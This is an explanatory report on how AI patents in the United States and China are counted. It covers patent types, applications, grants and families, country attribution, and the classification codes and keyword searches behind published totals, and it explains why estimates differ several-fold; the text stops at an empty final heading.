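# Comparing AI patenting in the United States and China: classification, translation and what the counts can support

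## What is a patent in each country, and what can be counted?

A patent is a legal right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. National offices grant patents country by country and publish most of the applications they receive, so researchers have long used patents to track what companies and countries invent. Much of this counting in artificial intelligence compares the United States with China. Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu, in *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), find that China has overtaken the United States in the number of AI patents per year. The size of such a lead depends heavily on what one counts. Neither country's office issues a document called an "AI patent", so whoever does the counting has to decide which patents qualify.

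This comparison covers two patent offices, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA). The USPTO's guidance for new inventors explains that a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from making the invention, but not permission to make it, and that a US patent has effect only in the United States and its territories. *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas and Murdick, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the system as an exchange. The inventor gets some years of exclusivity and in return must describe the invention well enough for others in the field to understand it and build on it, which also gives researchers who count patents a text to read.

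### One invention, two offices

A hypothetical firm in Shenzhen trains a neural network to find hairline cracks in battery cells from camera images. The firm needs two patents to protect this invention in both China and the United States, because neither patent has force in the other country.

The firm files first with CNIPA, in March 2023. China's Patent Law, in the English text published by WIPO (the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency), requires an abstract, a set of claims, and a description that would let a skilled person carry out the invention. If the firm files the same invention in the United States within twelve months, the USPTO treats the American application as though it had arrived on the Chinese filing date, which patent lawyers call priority. Before filing abroad, the firm must also ask CNIPA for a confidentiality check, which Chinese law requires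 for any invention made in China. (American law similarly requires a foreign filing license for inventions made in the United States.) The firm clears the check and files with the USPTO in February 2024.

Outsiders cannot count patent applications until they are published. CNIPA publishes an application promptly after 18 months, or earlier if the applicant asks, and the USPTO publishes most applications at 18 months or later. The latest year or two of any series of published applications is therefore incomplete, and a dip in those years may reflect the publication delay rather than a fall in filings.

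The USPTO examines every application unless the applicant withdraws it, whereas CNIPA normally waits for the applicant to request examination. If the applicant doesn't do so within three years, the law treats the application as withdrawn. In both offices, an examiner checks whether the invention is new, useful and more than an obvious step from what already exists. The examiner and applicant then usually negotiate over the claims until the office grants or refuses a patent. Thomas and Murdick put the average wait in 2020 at just under two years in the United States and between under two and over four years in China, depending on when the applicant requested examination. According to WIPO, the average delay at CNIPA had fallen to 15.5 months by 2024. Suppose the Shenzhen firm requests examination at once and gets its Chinese patent in November 2024 and its American one in February 2026.

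By then the invention has left four public documents: two published applications and two granted patents. A careless search will find it four times.

Researchers who count patents use different parts of these documents. The title and abstract summarize the invention, and the description explains how it works. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing. Under Article 64 of China's patent law, the claims set the limits of protection, and the description and drawings only help to interpret them. Applicants often rewrite claims during examination, so the claims in a granted patent may not match those in the published application. National drafting rules also affect how claims are worded. The front page lists the applicant, inventors, filing dates, classification codes, and citations of earlier patents and papers.

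### Which patents are comparable

Both countries use the word "patent" for several different rights.

| Right | What it covers | Term | Examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US utility patent | Processes, machines, manufactured articles, compositions of matter | 20 years from filing | Full |
| Chinese invention patent | Products, processes and improvements to them | 20 years from filing | Full, normally on request |
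| Chinese utility model | The shape or structure of a product | 10 years from filing | Preliminary |
| US design patent | The ornamental design of an article | 15 years from grant | For novelty and obviousness |
| Chinese design patent | The appearance of a product | 15 years from filing | Preliminary |

A fair comparison sets US utility patents against their Chinese counterparts, invention patents. The United States has no equivalent of China's utility model. The terms "utility patent" and "utility model" are easy to confuse. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026), for example, uses "utility patent" at one point to mean utility model.

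CNIPA granted about 972,000 invention patents in 2025, along with 1,461,000 utility models and 666,000 designs. Of these, only the invention patents are comparable to American utility patents, so counting all three as 3.1 million Chinese "patents" more than triples the relevant figure.

Utility models also have to meet a lower standard. Article 22 of the Chinese law requires an invention to have "prominent substantive features" and a utility model to have only "substantive features", and CNIPA grants utility models after a preliminary check. That check has become stricter. Rules in force since January 20, 2024 provide for examining whether a utility model plainly lacks inventiveness, as *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents* describes. Foreign firms make little use of utility models. In 2025, American applicants filed 36,743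 invention applications and 1,019 utility model applications in China, according to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*.

For AI the problem is smaller than these totals suggest. A utility model has to protect a physical shape or structure, which rules out methods and software, and Thomas and Murdick found in 2020 that utility models made up only around 3% of Chinese AI filings. The Shenzhen firm could not register its crack-finding method as a utility model, but it could register the rig that holds the camera. Article 9 also lets an applicant file for a utility model and an invention patent on the same invention on the same day, then give up the utility model when the invention patent is ready to be granted. If the firm does this for the rig, a count that includes both types will count the rig twice at a single office.

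### Applications, grants and families

After choosing the right type of patent, an analyst must decide whether to count applications or grants. An application shows that someone thought an invention was worth the fee. A grant shows that an examiner agreed it met the legal tests, but it comes later, and the delay varies by office and applicant. For this reason, WIPO's *Patents highlights*, a chapter of statistics on filings up to 2024, advises against comparing one year's applications with the same year's grants.

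A patent family is the set of all the documents, in one or more countries, that protect the same invention. Counting families avoids counting one invention several times when adding up filings across offices. The AI database that Thomas and Murdick used held 287,532 applications and grants from around the world, which belonged to 155,770 families. Counting by family delays the data, by up to three years according to WIPO.

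An international patent family is one with publications in at least two jurisdictions. WIPO reports a slightly different category, the "foreign-oriented" family, which includes at least one filing outside the applicant's home country. A Canadian firm that files only in the United States has a foreign-oriented family but not an international one.

People also count international applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. A single application secures a filing date in many countries at once, but it never becomes a patent by itself. The applicant has 30 months to decide where to pursue one.

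### Whose patent is it?

An office count sorts patents by the office that received or granted them, whoever the inventor was. An origin count sorts them by the country of the applicant or inventor, wherever they filed. Here is how the Shenzhen firm's single invention scores:

| Way of counting | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, by office | 1 | 1 |
| Applications, by origin | 2 | 0 |
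| Grants in 2024, by office | 1 | 0 |
| Patent families, by origin | 1 | 0 |
| International patent families, by origin | 1 | 0 |

The invention, made entirely in Shenzhen, adds one to the United States total in the office count and two to China's total in the origin count. If the firm had filed only in China, the invention would have added one to China's total in every count except the last, where it would have added nothing.

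Sources define a patent's "origin" differently. WIPO uses the residence of the first-named applicant. Others use the first inventor's address or the priority country, where the first filing was made. These usually agree, but not always. For example, IBM may patent work from its laboratories in China, and Alibaba has filed some patents through a company in the Cayman Islands. Thomas and Murdick compared the options on 7,335 machine-learning applications from 2019. The priority country matched the owner's country in 85% of cases and the first inventor's in 81%, so the country of origin depends on the rule for roughly one application in six.

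The actual totals vary greatly with the unit counted. The figures below cover all technologies, not just AI. The 2025 office figures are preliminary and come from the IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026), a joint release by the world's five largest patent offices. The 2025 origin figures are WIPO's, as reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), and the rest come directly from WIPO. The last column shows the Chinese figure divided by the American one.

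| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications by office, 2025 | 1,927,500 | 608,876 | 3.2 |
| Applications by origin, 2025 | 1.9 million | 489,766 | 3.9 |
| Share of world's patent families by origin, 2022 | nearly 70% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Applications filed abroad, 2024 | 123,714 | 231,536 | 0.5 |
| Share of foreign-oriented families, 2020–2021 | 12.4% | 20.6% | 0.6 |

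Depending on what is counted, China leads the United States ten to one or trails it by nearly half, and all the numbers in the table are correct. The ratio rises from 3.9 to 10 when families are counted instead of individual filings. American applicants often file the same invention in several countries, and a family count treats those filings as one. Chinese applicants mostly file each invention once, so counting families reduces their total much less.

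### Why applicants file at home

Between 2020 and 2022, 96.7% of patent families originating in China were filed at only one patent office. In 2024, Chinese applicants made only 6.9% of their filings abroad, the lowest share among the twenty largest countries of origin. The share for American applicants was about 46%, calculated from WIPO's totals.

Applicants everywhere normally file at home first. The home application sets the priority date, and each foreign application then takes more money and time and follows another country's rules. A foreign firm with no office in China must hire a Chinese patent agency. A patent is only worth having where the owner expects to sell or to face competitors, so an applicant with a very large home market may not need one elsewhere. WIPO gives the size of the Chinese economy as one reason Chinese applicants file mostly at home. Applicants from small economies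 often file abroad. More than 70% of Dutch and Swiss patent families cover two or more offices, and 90.5% of Israeli applications go abroad. Chinese filing subsidies may also have increased domestic filings. Still, China's filings abroad grew 3.6-fold between 2014 and 2024.

Applicants' tendency to file in their home country also skews office counts. According to WIPO, residents filed 91.5% of the applications at CNIPA in 2024. At the USPTO, Americans filed roughly 270,000 of 603,194 applications, or about 45%. A CNIPA total therefore approximates Chinese applicants' activity to within about a tenth, but a USPTO total is a poor measure of American applicants' activity.

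### Finding the AI patents

Patent offices give every published application one or more classification codes so that examiners can find earlier inventions of the same kind. WIPO runs the International Patent Classification (IPC), which offices around the world use. The European Patent Office and the USPTO jointly run the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which keeps the IPC's basic layout but divides it much more finely. Codes in both systems go from broad to narrow. For example, G is physics, G06 is computing, G06N is computing based on specific computational models, and G06N 3/02 is neural networks. The crack detector might get that last code, plus one under G06T for image analysis and one under H01M for batteries. But the person classifying it might see it mainly as a way of testing materials and leave out G06N. Because codes alone can miss AI, Thomas and Murdick combined codes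 from both systems with keywords.

Other researchers train a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort documents. Any of these filters will flag some patents that are not about AI and miss some that are, and each type of error has a standard measure.

Suppose that experts have read 1,000 patents and found 100 that really are AI. A filter flags 120 of the 1,000, and 90 of those are among the experts' 100. Precision is the share of flagged patents that really are AI: 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of real AI patents that the filter flagged: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The two together fix how far off the total will be:

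flagged patents = real AI patents × recall ÷ precision

Here that gives 100 × 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 120, an overcount of 20%. A filter with 80% recall and 80% precision would flag 100 patents. That total would be correct, but 20 of the flagged patents would not be AI patents, which could distort a breakdown by owner.

The classifier in *AI Patents in the United States and China* has a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. It should therefore flag about 94 patents for every 100 actual AI patents (recall divided by precision), a small undercount. A small error does little harm to a comparison of two countries as long as it is the same size in both.

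A precision score measured on one country's patents may not hold for another's, partly because the score carries over only if AI is about as common in both. The filter with 75% precision wrongly flagged 30 of the 900 patents that were not AI, or one in thirty. If it makes mistakes at the same rates on another 1,000 patents, of which only 20 are AI, it will find 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 33 of the other 980. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to 35%, and the count is about two and a half times the true number.

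## Why do published counts of AI patents differ several-fold?

Published totals for 2025 range from about 107,000 AI patents to more than 435,000. The low figure comes from *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release by IFI CLAIMS, a commercial supplier of patent data. The high figure comes from WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), which mainly covers generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code) but also gives a total for all AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives 131,121 for 2024. The 2023 figures in *AI Patents in the United States and China* add up to 231,499 at just two patent offices. The table also includes a count of applications from a longer IFI CLAIMS report, *Inventing AI* (2026).

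| Source | Year | Unit | How it assigns a country | Data | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024, by grant | Families with a grant | Office that granted first | PATSTAT (European Patent Office) | 131,121 worldwide; China 74.2%, US 12.1% |
| *AI Patents in the United States and China* | 2023, by grant | Grants | Granting office | USPTO and CNIPA records | CNIPA 183,302; USPTO 48,197 |
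| WIPO, all AI | 2025, by first publication | Families | Inventor's location | EconSight and IFI CLAIMS | Over 435,000 worldwide |
| WIPO, generative AI | 2025, by first publication | Families | Inventor's location | EconSight and IFI CLAIMS | 37,808 worldwide |
| IFI CLAIMS | 2025, by grant | Grants | Office, for its US figures | IFI CLAIMS | 107,279 worldwide |
| IFI CLAIMS | 2025 | Applications | Office, for its US figures | IFI CLAIMS | 209,518 worldwide |

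Stanford HAI gives the US count as 15,290 in the text and 15,920 in a chart. Only 15,920 fits the 12.1% share, so two digits are probably swapped in the text.

### Grants, applications or families

IFI CLAIMS offers the cleanest comparison between counting applications and counting grants, because its two totals share a data source and a year. It found nearly twice as many AI applications as AI grants. The gap is wider in an older edition of Stanford's AI Index. Its patent chapter, *Research and Development* (2024), divides the AI patents of 2022 into 62,264 granted and 128,952 not granted, so counting all of them gives about three times as many as counting only grants.

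The share of applications not granted rose from 42.2% in 2015 to 67.4% in 2022. Many recent applications are still waiting for a decision, and the queue grows when filings grow quickly, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that examiners became stricter.

Counting patent families instead of individual filings lowers the total, and counting only international families lowers it much further. Of WIPO's 37,808 generative AI families in 2025, 3,297 were international.

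The largest gap in the table, however, must come from how each organization defines AI, not from the unit it counts. WIPO's count of AI families is about twice IFI CLAIMS's count of AI applications, though a count of families should be smaller. Both counts also draw on IFI CLAIMS data, which WIPO obtained through the analytics firm EconSight.

### Office or origin

*AI Patents in the United States and China* counts patents by patent office rather than by the owner's country, although it calls them US and Chinese AI patents. Five of the ten largest holders of AI patents at the USPTO are Japanese or South Korean (Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba), while all ten at CNIPA are Chinese. Foreign companies reach the Chinese top ten only in some subfields, such as natural language processing, where Microsoft, IBM and Google all appear. Counting by the owner's country would move Canon's American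 patents to Japan but change China's total much less.

According to its methods appendix, Stanford HAI's report counts each patent family once, under the office that granted it a patent first. The rule is easy to misread because the report calls the United States a "contributor" of patents, which suggests a count by origin. The hypothetical Shenzhen firm from the previous section received its Chinese patent in November 2024 and its American one in February 2026, so its invention would add one to China's total for 2024, and the American grant would add nothing. The invention would have counted as American if the USPTO had granted its patent first, and so would a Samsung invention.

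India's figures show how much the rule for attributing patents to countries can matter. Stanford HAI counts about 530 AI patents for India in 2024. NCSES, the statistics agency of the US National Science Foundation, credits India with 954 in the same year in *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026). NCSES counts only international patents, which should make its figure smaller, but it attributes them by where the inventors live, so it includes Indian inventors' patents at foreign offices. The two sources also define AI differently, so attribution may not account for the whole gap.

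Counts by inventor location also differ in how they credit inventions with inventors in more than one country. WIPO credits a patent family to every country where one of its inventors is located, so its national figures overlap. For its 2024 indicators, NCSES divided the credit, so an invention by two people in California and one in Beijing would add two-thirds to the American total and one-third to the Chinese total.

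Other researchers sort patents by applicant. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's position in AI, assigns the patents behind the AI Index's 2025 edition to the countries where the applicants are incorporated. This method gives the Cayman Islands 1,753 AI patents, more than Israel's 1,609. The company database used in the study had no applicant information for about 17% of the patents.

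### Filing, publication or grant

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, filed almost 3,000 generative AI patent families in 2023, and they became public in 2025. WIPO counts families by year of first publication, so its figures for Japan jump from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. A count by filing date would put most of that jump in 2023. A count of grants would show a later and probably smaller jump, because examiners may refuse some applications.

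Patenting prompted by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, appears late in the data for the same reason. WIPO's worldwide count of generative AI patent families doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. Much of that growth reflects decisions companies made one or two years earlier.

Our World in Data warns about such delays on its chart *Artificial intelligence patents submitted* (2026), which uses data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The warning also applies to IFI CLAIMS, which describes its 209,518 applications as "filed" in 2025. Because of the 18-month publication delay, many applications filed in 2025 were not yet public when the company published its report in July 2026. The figure is either far from complete or, more likely, a count of applications published in 2025.

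Grant dates avoid this problem, but they depend on examiners as well as inventors. An office that works through a backlog will report more AI patents that year even if invention has not increased.

### How wide is "AI"?

Sources disagree even when they count grants for the same year. IFI CLAIMS reports that grants worldwide rose 83% in the three years to 2025, which implies about 58,600 in 2022. The AI Index's 2024 edition gives 62,264 for 2022. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 122,511 for 2023, up 29.6% in a year, which implies about 94,500 for 2022.

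*AI Patents in the United States and China* uses a broader definition than any of these, classing about one in five of the patents that each office granted in 2023 as AI. It counts 183,302 AI patents at CNIPA, while the AI Index's 2025 edition counts about 85,400 for China in the same year. The AI Index counts patent families rather than individual patents, but almost all Chinese families include only one office, so that can explain little of the difference. Most of it must come from the definition.

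The paper's largest category, planning and control, alone covers around 14% of all patents. One example in its appendix is a controller that adjusts the cooling of a computer processor using fuzzy logic, a set of rules for handling values such as "fairly hot". Someone looking for machine learning patents would probably leave it out. Stanford HAI and IFI CLAIMS instead search for keywords and classification codes, so their counts depend on which ones they choose.

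The definition also explains why generative AI makes up 8.7% of WIPO's AI families but 23% of IFI CLAIMS's AI applications. Their generative AI counts are fairly close, at 37,808 families and about 48,000 applications. They differ much more on other AI, where WIPO finds almost 400,000 families and IFI CLAIMS finds about 161,000 applications.

Percentages can mislead even more than totals, because both the numerator and the denominator vary. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that AI accounts for about 1.5% of the patents granted to Chinese applicants and 8.6% of those granted to Americans, which makes the United States look far more specialized in AI. But the Chinese share is based on a total of 14.7 million patents for 2010 to 2023. CNIPA granted only about 5.4 million invention patents in those years, so that total probably includes utility models. Dividing by 5.4 million would raise the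 Chinese share to about 4%.

### The AI Index changed its source

The AI Index's count of AI patents for 2022 rose by about half between the 2024 and 2025 editions, from 62,264 to roughly 94,500. The 2024 edition used patent data from CSET, according to the chart site Voronoi. For the 2025 edition, Stanford's team switched to PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's database, and built its own search from keywords and classification codes, as *Owning the Intelligence* describes.

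The new source and search must account for nearly all of the increase in the older figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) says that grants had grown more than 31-fold since 2010, which implies about 2,000 patents in 2010. The next edition gives 3,833 for that year. Late-arriving records could explain a small upward revision to a recent year, but few records from 2010 could still have been missing in 2024.

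Combining counts from the two editions overstates growth. The combined figures show a 97% increase, from 62,264 in 2022 to 122,511 in 2023, while the 2025 edition reports 29.6% on a consistent basis.

The 2025 and 2026 editions are much more consistent with each other. Both use PATSTAT, and their figures for 2010 are nearly the same (3,833 and 3,866). The 2026 edition reports growth of 8.2% in 2024, which implies about 121,200 grants in 2023, 1% below the 2025 edition's figure. A change in methods is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in China's share from 69.7% in 2023 to 74.2% in 2024.

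### Checking the 2023 totals

*AI Patents in the United States and China* puts the total number of US patents granted in 2023, in all technologies, at 227,499. The USPTO reports granting roughly 310,000 utility patents that year, so more than a quarter appear to be missing from the paper's total. The paper's count of invention patents granted by CNIPA, 895,488, is only about 3% below the office's figure of around 921,000.

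The paper's American total also seems too low, given its other numbers. It reports 659,504 AI patents at the USPTO from 2010 to 2023 and an average AI share of 16.2%, which works out to about 290,000 total grants in a typical year.

Fang and his co-authors treat the decline in American patenting since 2020, both in AI and overall, as real. USPTO grants did fall by a little over a tenth, from about 350,000 in 2020 to about 310,000 in 2023. A fall to 227,499 would be about three times as steep. AI patenting may not have declined at all in those years. IFI CLAIMS found that American AI grants rose steeply from 2018 to 2023 and were about 7% lower by 2025.

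Missing records for the last few years would explain both the low total and the apparent decline. They would barely change the AI share if the missing patents resemble the rest. Applying the paper's 2023 share of 21.2% to 310,000 grants gives about 66,000 American AI patents, instead of 48,197.

The paper also says that China's AI total exceeds the American one by "approximately a factor of two", citing the 2023 figures as an example, but those figures give a ratio of 3.8. Scaling both countries to the official totals lowers it to 2.9. For 2010 to 2023 as a whole, the two countries' totals are almost equal. A factor of two might be right for some period of recent years, but the paper does not specify one.

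### What each choice does to the ratio

The table below shows the Chinese figure divided by the American one under different choices. The first four rows start from the same data set and change one thing at a time.

| Count | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grants by office, 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | 1.0 |
| AI grants by office, 2023 only | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| The same, scaled to official totals | about 189,000 | about 66,000 | 2.9 |
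| The same, home applicants only (rough estimate) | about 172,000 | about 30,000 | 5.8 |
| AI families by office of first grant, 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| AI grants by applicant's country, 2010–2023 | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |
| Generative AI families by inventor, 2025 | 24,000–30,000 | about 4,380 | 5.5–6.8 |

The period a count covers makes a large difference because the United States built up its total earlier. The two countries' cumulative figures are level, but China was well ahead in 2023 alone.

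The estimate in the fourth row assumes that residents' share of AI patents at each office equals their share of all applications in 2024, which was 91.5% at CNIPA and about 45% at the USPTO. On that assumption, removing foreign applicants doubles the ratio. The estimate leaves out patents that each country's applicants obtained abroad. It would also be too high if Americans hold a larger share of AI patents at the USPTO than of patents there in general.

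The fifth row, from Stanford HAI, combines a narrower definition of AI with the first-grant rule. Compared with the scaled 2023 figures, China's count falls by about half and the American count by about three-quarters. The first-grant rule probably explains part of why the American count falls further, since the USPTO grants many patents on inventions that another office has already approved.

The range for China in the last row is an estimate, because WIPO gives only a combined figure of more than 43,000 families for 2024 and 2025. The world total for 2024 was 18,862, so at least 24,000 of the Chinese families must belong to 2025. Subtracting the American and Japanese families from the 2025 world total leaves at most about 30,000 for China, ignoring families with inventors in more than one country.

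China leads in every single-year count in the table, by a factor of roughly three to seven. It also leads in patents overall. In the 2023 data from *AI Patents in the United States and China*, CNIPA granted 3.9 times as many patents as the USPTO across all technologies and 3.8 times as many in AI.

The sources also give different dates for when China moved ahead. According to Voronoi, China took the lead in 2013 in the CSET data behind the AI Index's 2024 edition. In the 2026 edition, the American share of the world's AI grants peaked at 42.8% in 2015, while China's rose from under 20% over the past decade, which suggests a later date. *AI Patents in the United States and China* puts it in 2020. The choice of series therefore affects whether China's 2017 national AI plan could be credited with the lead, which came four years before the plan in one series and three years after it in another.

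## Do classification codes and keywords pick out the same inventions in both systems?

Classification codes and keywords only partly pick out the same inventions in both systems. Many of the counts compared above come from searches that combine the two. Patents from both countries carry IPC codes, but the USPTO classifies mainly in the finer CPC, and some of the codes these searches use exist only in the CPC. The organizations that design the searches also differ in what they count as AI.

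### How a rule-based search works

An analyst starts with core codes, which are so closely tied to AI that any patent with one counts as an AI patent. A typical example is G06N 3/02, the code for neural networks. Including all of G06N is riskier because the subclass also covers quantum computing, under G06N 10.

Wider codes cover AI along with much else. Image analysis, G06T 7, includes inventions that use neural networks and inventions that only compare the brightness of pixels. The analyst therefore counts a patent with a wider code only if its text also contains a phrase such as "neural network". The last step is to merge the two lists and remove duplicates. If C is the set of patents with a core code, W the set with a wider code and K the set with a keyword, then:

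AI patents = C ∪ (W ∩ K)

Suppose 500 patents have a core code, 700 have a wider code and a keyword, and 300 of these patents meet both conditions. Counting those 300 once gives a total of 900, not 1,200. To count inventions instead of documents, an analyst then groups the 900 into patent families.

This kind of search can count one patent in a family and miss another. For example, CNIPA might give the Chinese patent for the Shenzhen firm's crack detector only the IPC codes for image analysis (G06T 7/00) and for finding flaws in materials (G01N 21/88). Neither is a core code, so the search would find the patent only if its text contained the right Chinese phrase. The USPTO might also give the American patent G06T 2207/20084, a CPC code for image analysis that uses neural networks. If the analyst treats that as a core code, the search will find the American patent whatever its wording, even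 if it misses the Chinese one.

### What the main search rules include

Later searches for AI patents followed the pattern of a 2019 WIPO report. *PATENTSCOPE人工智能索引*, the AI index for WIPO's patent search service, uses the same categories as that report and an equivalent search. Some CPC codes are enough on their own for its general AI search to include a patent, but key phrases count only in combination with codes.

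WIPO sorts AI patents in three ways. Techniques, such as machine learning, fuzzy logic and expert systems, describe how an invention works. Functional applications, such as computer vision, speech processing and robotics, describe what it does. Application fields, from agriculture to telecommunications, describe where people use it.

The index depends heavily on the CPC. For neural networks, it lists 29 CPC codes, including codes for welding, plastic molding and engine control, but only two IPC codes. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, it lists phrases but no codes. An analyst who applies the index to documents that carry only IPC codes must rely much more on keywords.

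The phrases are also dated. Those listed under deep learning include "convolutional", "recurrent" and "LSTM", which name types of neural network that were popular in the 2010s, but not "transformer", the type behind most current language models. A patent on a language model therefore has fewer ways to qualify, though it could still do so through a code or another phrase.

Thomas and Murdick adapted WIPO's search in 2020 for the database that CSET built with 1790 Analytics, a patent analysis firm. They used a tighter set of codes and keywords, so their collection was somewhat smaller. They kept the three ways of sorting and added newer categories such as semiconductors. One family can fall into several categories. For example, a self-driving car that uses machine learning to understand spoken commands belongs under machine learning, speech processing and transportation. The category counts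 therefore add up to more than the total number of families.

The most recent of these rules comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics. *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (Dernis, Aranda, Guellec and Liu, 2025) combines groups of CPC codes with a list of AI keywords and phrases. The method builds on earlier definitions, takes account of generative AI, and is designed to let analysts easily add new codes and terms.

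According to the OECD's acknowledgments, AI experts and patent examiners from Australia and France helped to validate the new definition. The acknowledgments list no examiners from the USPTO or CNIPA, whose validation would have been more useful for this comparison because they know how their own offices apply the codes.

According to a summary by NRAT (2025), Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, the OECD's report concentrates on international applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, although analysts can apply its method to other patent data. These applications are easier to compare because they all go through one system, but they cover only a small part of Chinese patenting. By March 2020, the CSET database held 13,487 international AI applications that began with an American filing and 2,894 that began with a Chinese one, even though China already had more AI patent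 families than the United States.

### Four methods on the same patents

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, tested how much the choice of method matters. They applied four methods to all the patents that the USPTO granted from 1990 to 2019:

- **Keywords.** A patent counts if its text contains any of about 40 terms, such as "machine learning", "robot" or "pattern recognition". The list comes from a 2018 economics paper by Cockburn, Henderson and Stern.
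- **Science citations.** A patent counts if it cites at least one scientific paper in the field of AI.
- **WIPO.** This is the 2019 search by codes and keywords.
- **USPTO.** A patent counts if the classifier behind the USPTO's Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) flags it.

| Method | Patents flagged, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2010–2019 | From US applicants | From Japanese applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
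| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% | 62% | 14% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 91% | 75% | 8% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 302% | 65% | 15% |
| USPTO (AIPD) | 595,047 | 107% | 72% | 10% |

Together, the four methods flagged about 732,000 different US patents. All four flagged the same 10,062 of these, or 1.37%. In 2019, AI made up about 3% of US patents by the narrowest method and nearly 17% by the broadest.

Agreement is low partly because the keyword method flagged only 54,145 patents, so all four methods could agree on at most 7.4% of the 732,000. Actual agreement was far below that limit, with fewer than one in five of the keyword patents appearing in all three of the other sets. Hötte and colleagues also compared the methods two at a time, dividing the number of patents that both methods flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The result was around 20% at best and often much lower.

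The methods also show different trends. Between 2010 and 2019, AI patents grew nearly fivefold when counted by keywords, but only about doubled in the AIPD.

Some of the differences have clear causes. A robot arm that follows a fixed path can count as AI under the keyword method because "robot" is on the keyword list. About 31% of the keyword patents fall in the CPC section for industrial operations and transport, compared with 4% of the AIPD's patents, and Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is among the largest owners of the keyword patents. The citation method favors fields where inventors often cite research. Pharmaceutical companies account for 17% of its patents and about 1% of the patents in each of the other sets. The citation method also misses any AI patent that cites no scientific papers, and only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cited any.

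Two searches can each work well and still find few of the same patents if one covers only machine learning and the other covers any use of AI, so low overlap doesn't show which method is right. But poor accuracy probably adds to the disagreement. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* evaluates widely used methods and reports substantial limitations in their performance.

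The test by Hötte and her colleagues stops in 2019, before the boom in generative AI, and includes no patents granted in China. All the disagreement therefore arises within one office and one language. A comparison with China adds differences in coding and translation.

### How a definition can decide who leads

A broader definition raises every country's total, but not by the same proportion. Suppose country A has 300 patents on machine learning and 100 on automatic control, while country B has 200 and 300. Country A leads by 300 to 200 if only machine learning counts as AI. If control counts too, country B leads by 500 to 400, even though the inventions are the same.

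The four-method study shows the same effect with real patents. American applicants hold about four times as many AI patents as Japanese applicants under WIPO's method and about nine times as many under the citation method, even though the office, the period and the rule for assigning patents to countries are the same. Chinese applicants hold only 1% or 2% of the patents in each set, so the rounded shares are too coarse to make the same comparison with China.

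Definitions can also affect the comparison between China and the United States because the two countries specialize differently. In 2020, Thomas and Murdick found that Chinese AI patenting concentrated on computer vision, while American patenting was spread more evenly across fields. A search that defines image recognition broadly will therefore tend to favor China, while one that defines it strictly and other fields loosely would favor the United States.

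Still, none of the definitions compared in the previous section reverses China's recent lead.

### Who assigns the codes

At the USPTO, contractors have long assigned the first CPC codes to new applications, and examiners can correct them. The USPTO then produces IPC codes largely by converting the CPC codes with a table. CNIPA classifies its patents directly in the IPC and arranges its annual statistics by IPC section. Its table of 2023 applications, *发明、实用新型专利申请按IPC部的分类统计表(2023年)*, divides 1,570,514 invention applications among the eight sections, the broadest level of the IPC, which are far too broad to isolate AI.

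CNIPA uses software for the initial classification of patent applications. According to WIPO's *知识产权局人工智能举措指数*, an index of AI projects at patent offices, the system sorts new applications in batches and is precise to the subclass level. It can therefore place an invention in G06N, but people probably still choose between neural networks and another branch of G06N. The index lists CNIPA under an agency that China abolished in 2018, so the current software may be better.

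Many Chinese patents carry CPC codes in international databases. In 2013, CNIPA's predecessor agreed with the European Patent Office to begin adding these codes to new invention applications. Databases may also copy codes from one member of a patent family to the others, so a Chinese invention with an American or European counterpart can receive detailed CPC codes. However, most Chinese families have no foreign counterpart.

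Nearly 65 million documents worldwide had CPC codes by 2022, according to the committee that oversees the IPC at WIPO. That total doesn't measure how completely the codes cover Chinese AI patents, so an analyst has to check that coverage before running a CPC-based search.

Gaps in CPC coverage could make one country appear to lead when the two are level. Suppose each country has 1,000 AI patents, and a search finds 90% of those with CPC codes but only 50% of those without. If all the American patents have CPC codes, the search finds 900. If only 600 of the Chinese patents have them, it finds 540 of those and 200 of the other 400, or 740 in total. The United States then appears to lead by more than 20%.

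An analyst can avoid this problem by searching both countries with IPC codes alone, but this coarser search either misses more AI patents in both countries or depends more on keywords. The two offices may also still code the same invention differently, because the American codes come mostly from a conversion table and the Chinese ones from direct classification.

The best test would be to compare the codes on patents from the same family at the two offices. No such comparison for AI seems to have been published. The test would have to allow for differences in the claims, since an applicant may end up protecting a camera system in one country and a training method in the other. The two patents could then carry different codes even if neither office made a mistake. The results also might not apply to the great majority of Chinese inventions, for which applicants seek patents only in China.

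### What happens when codes change

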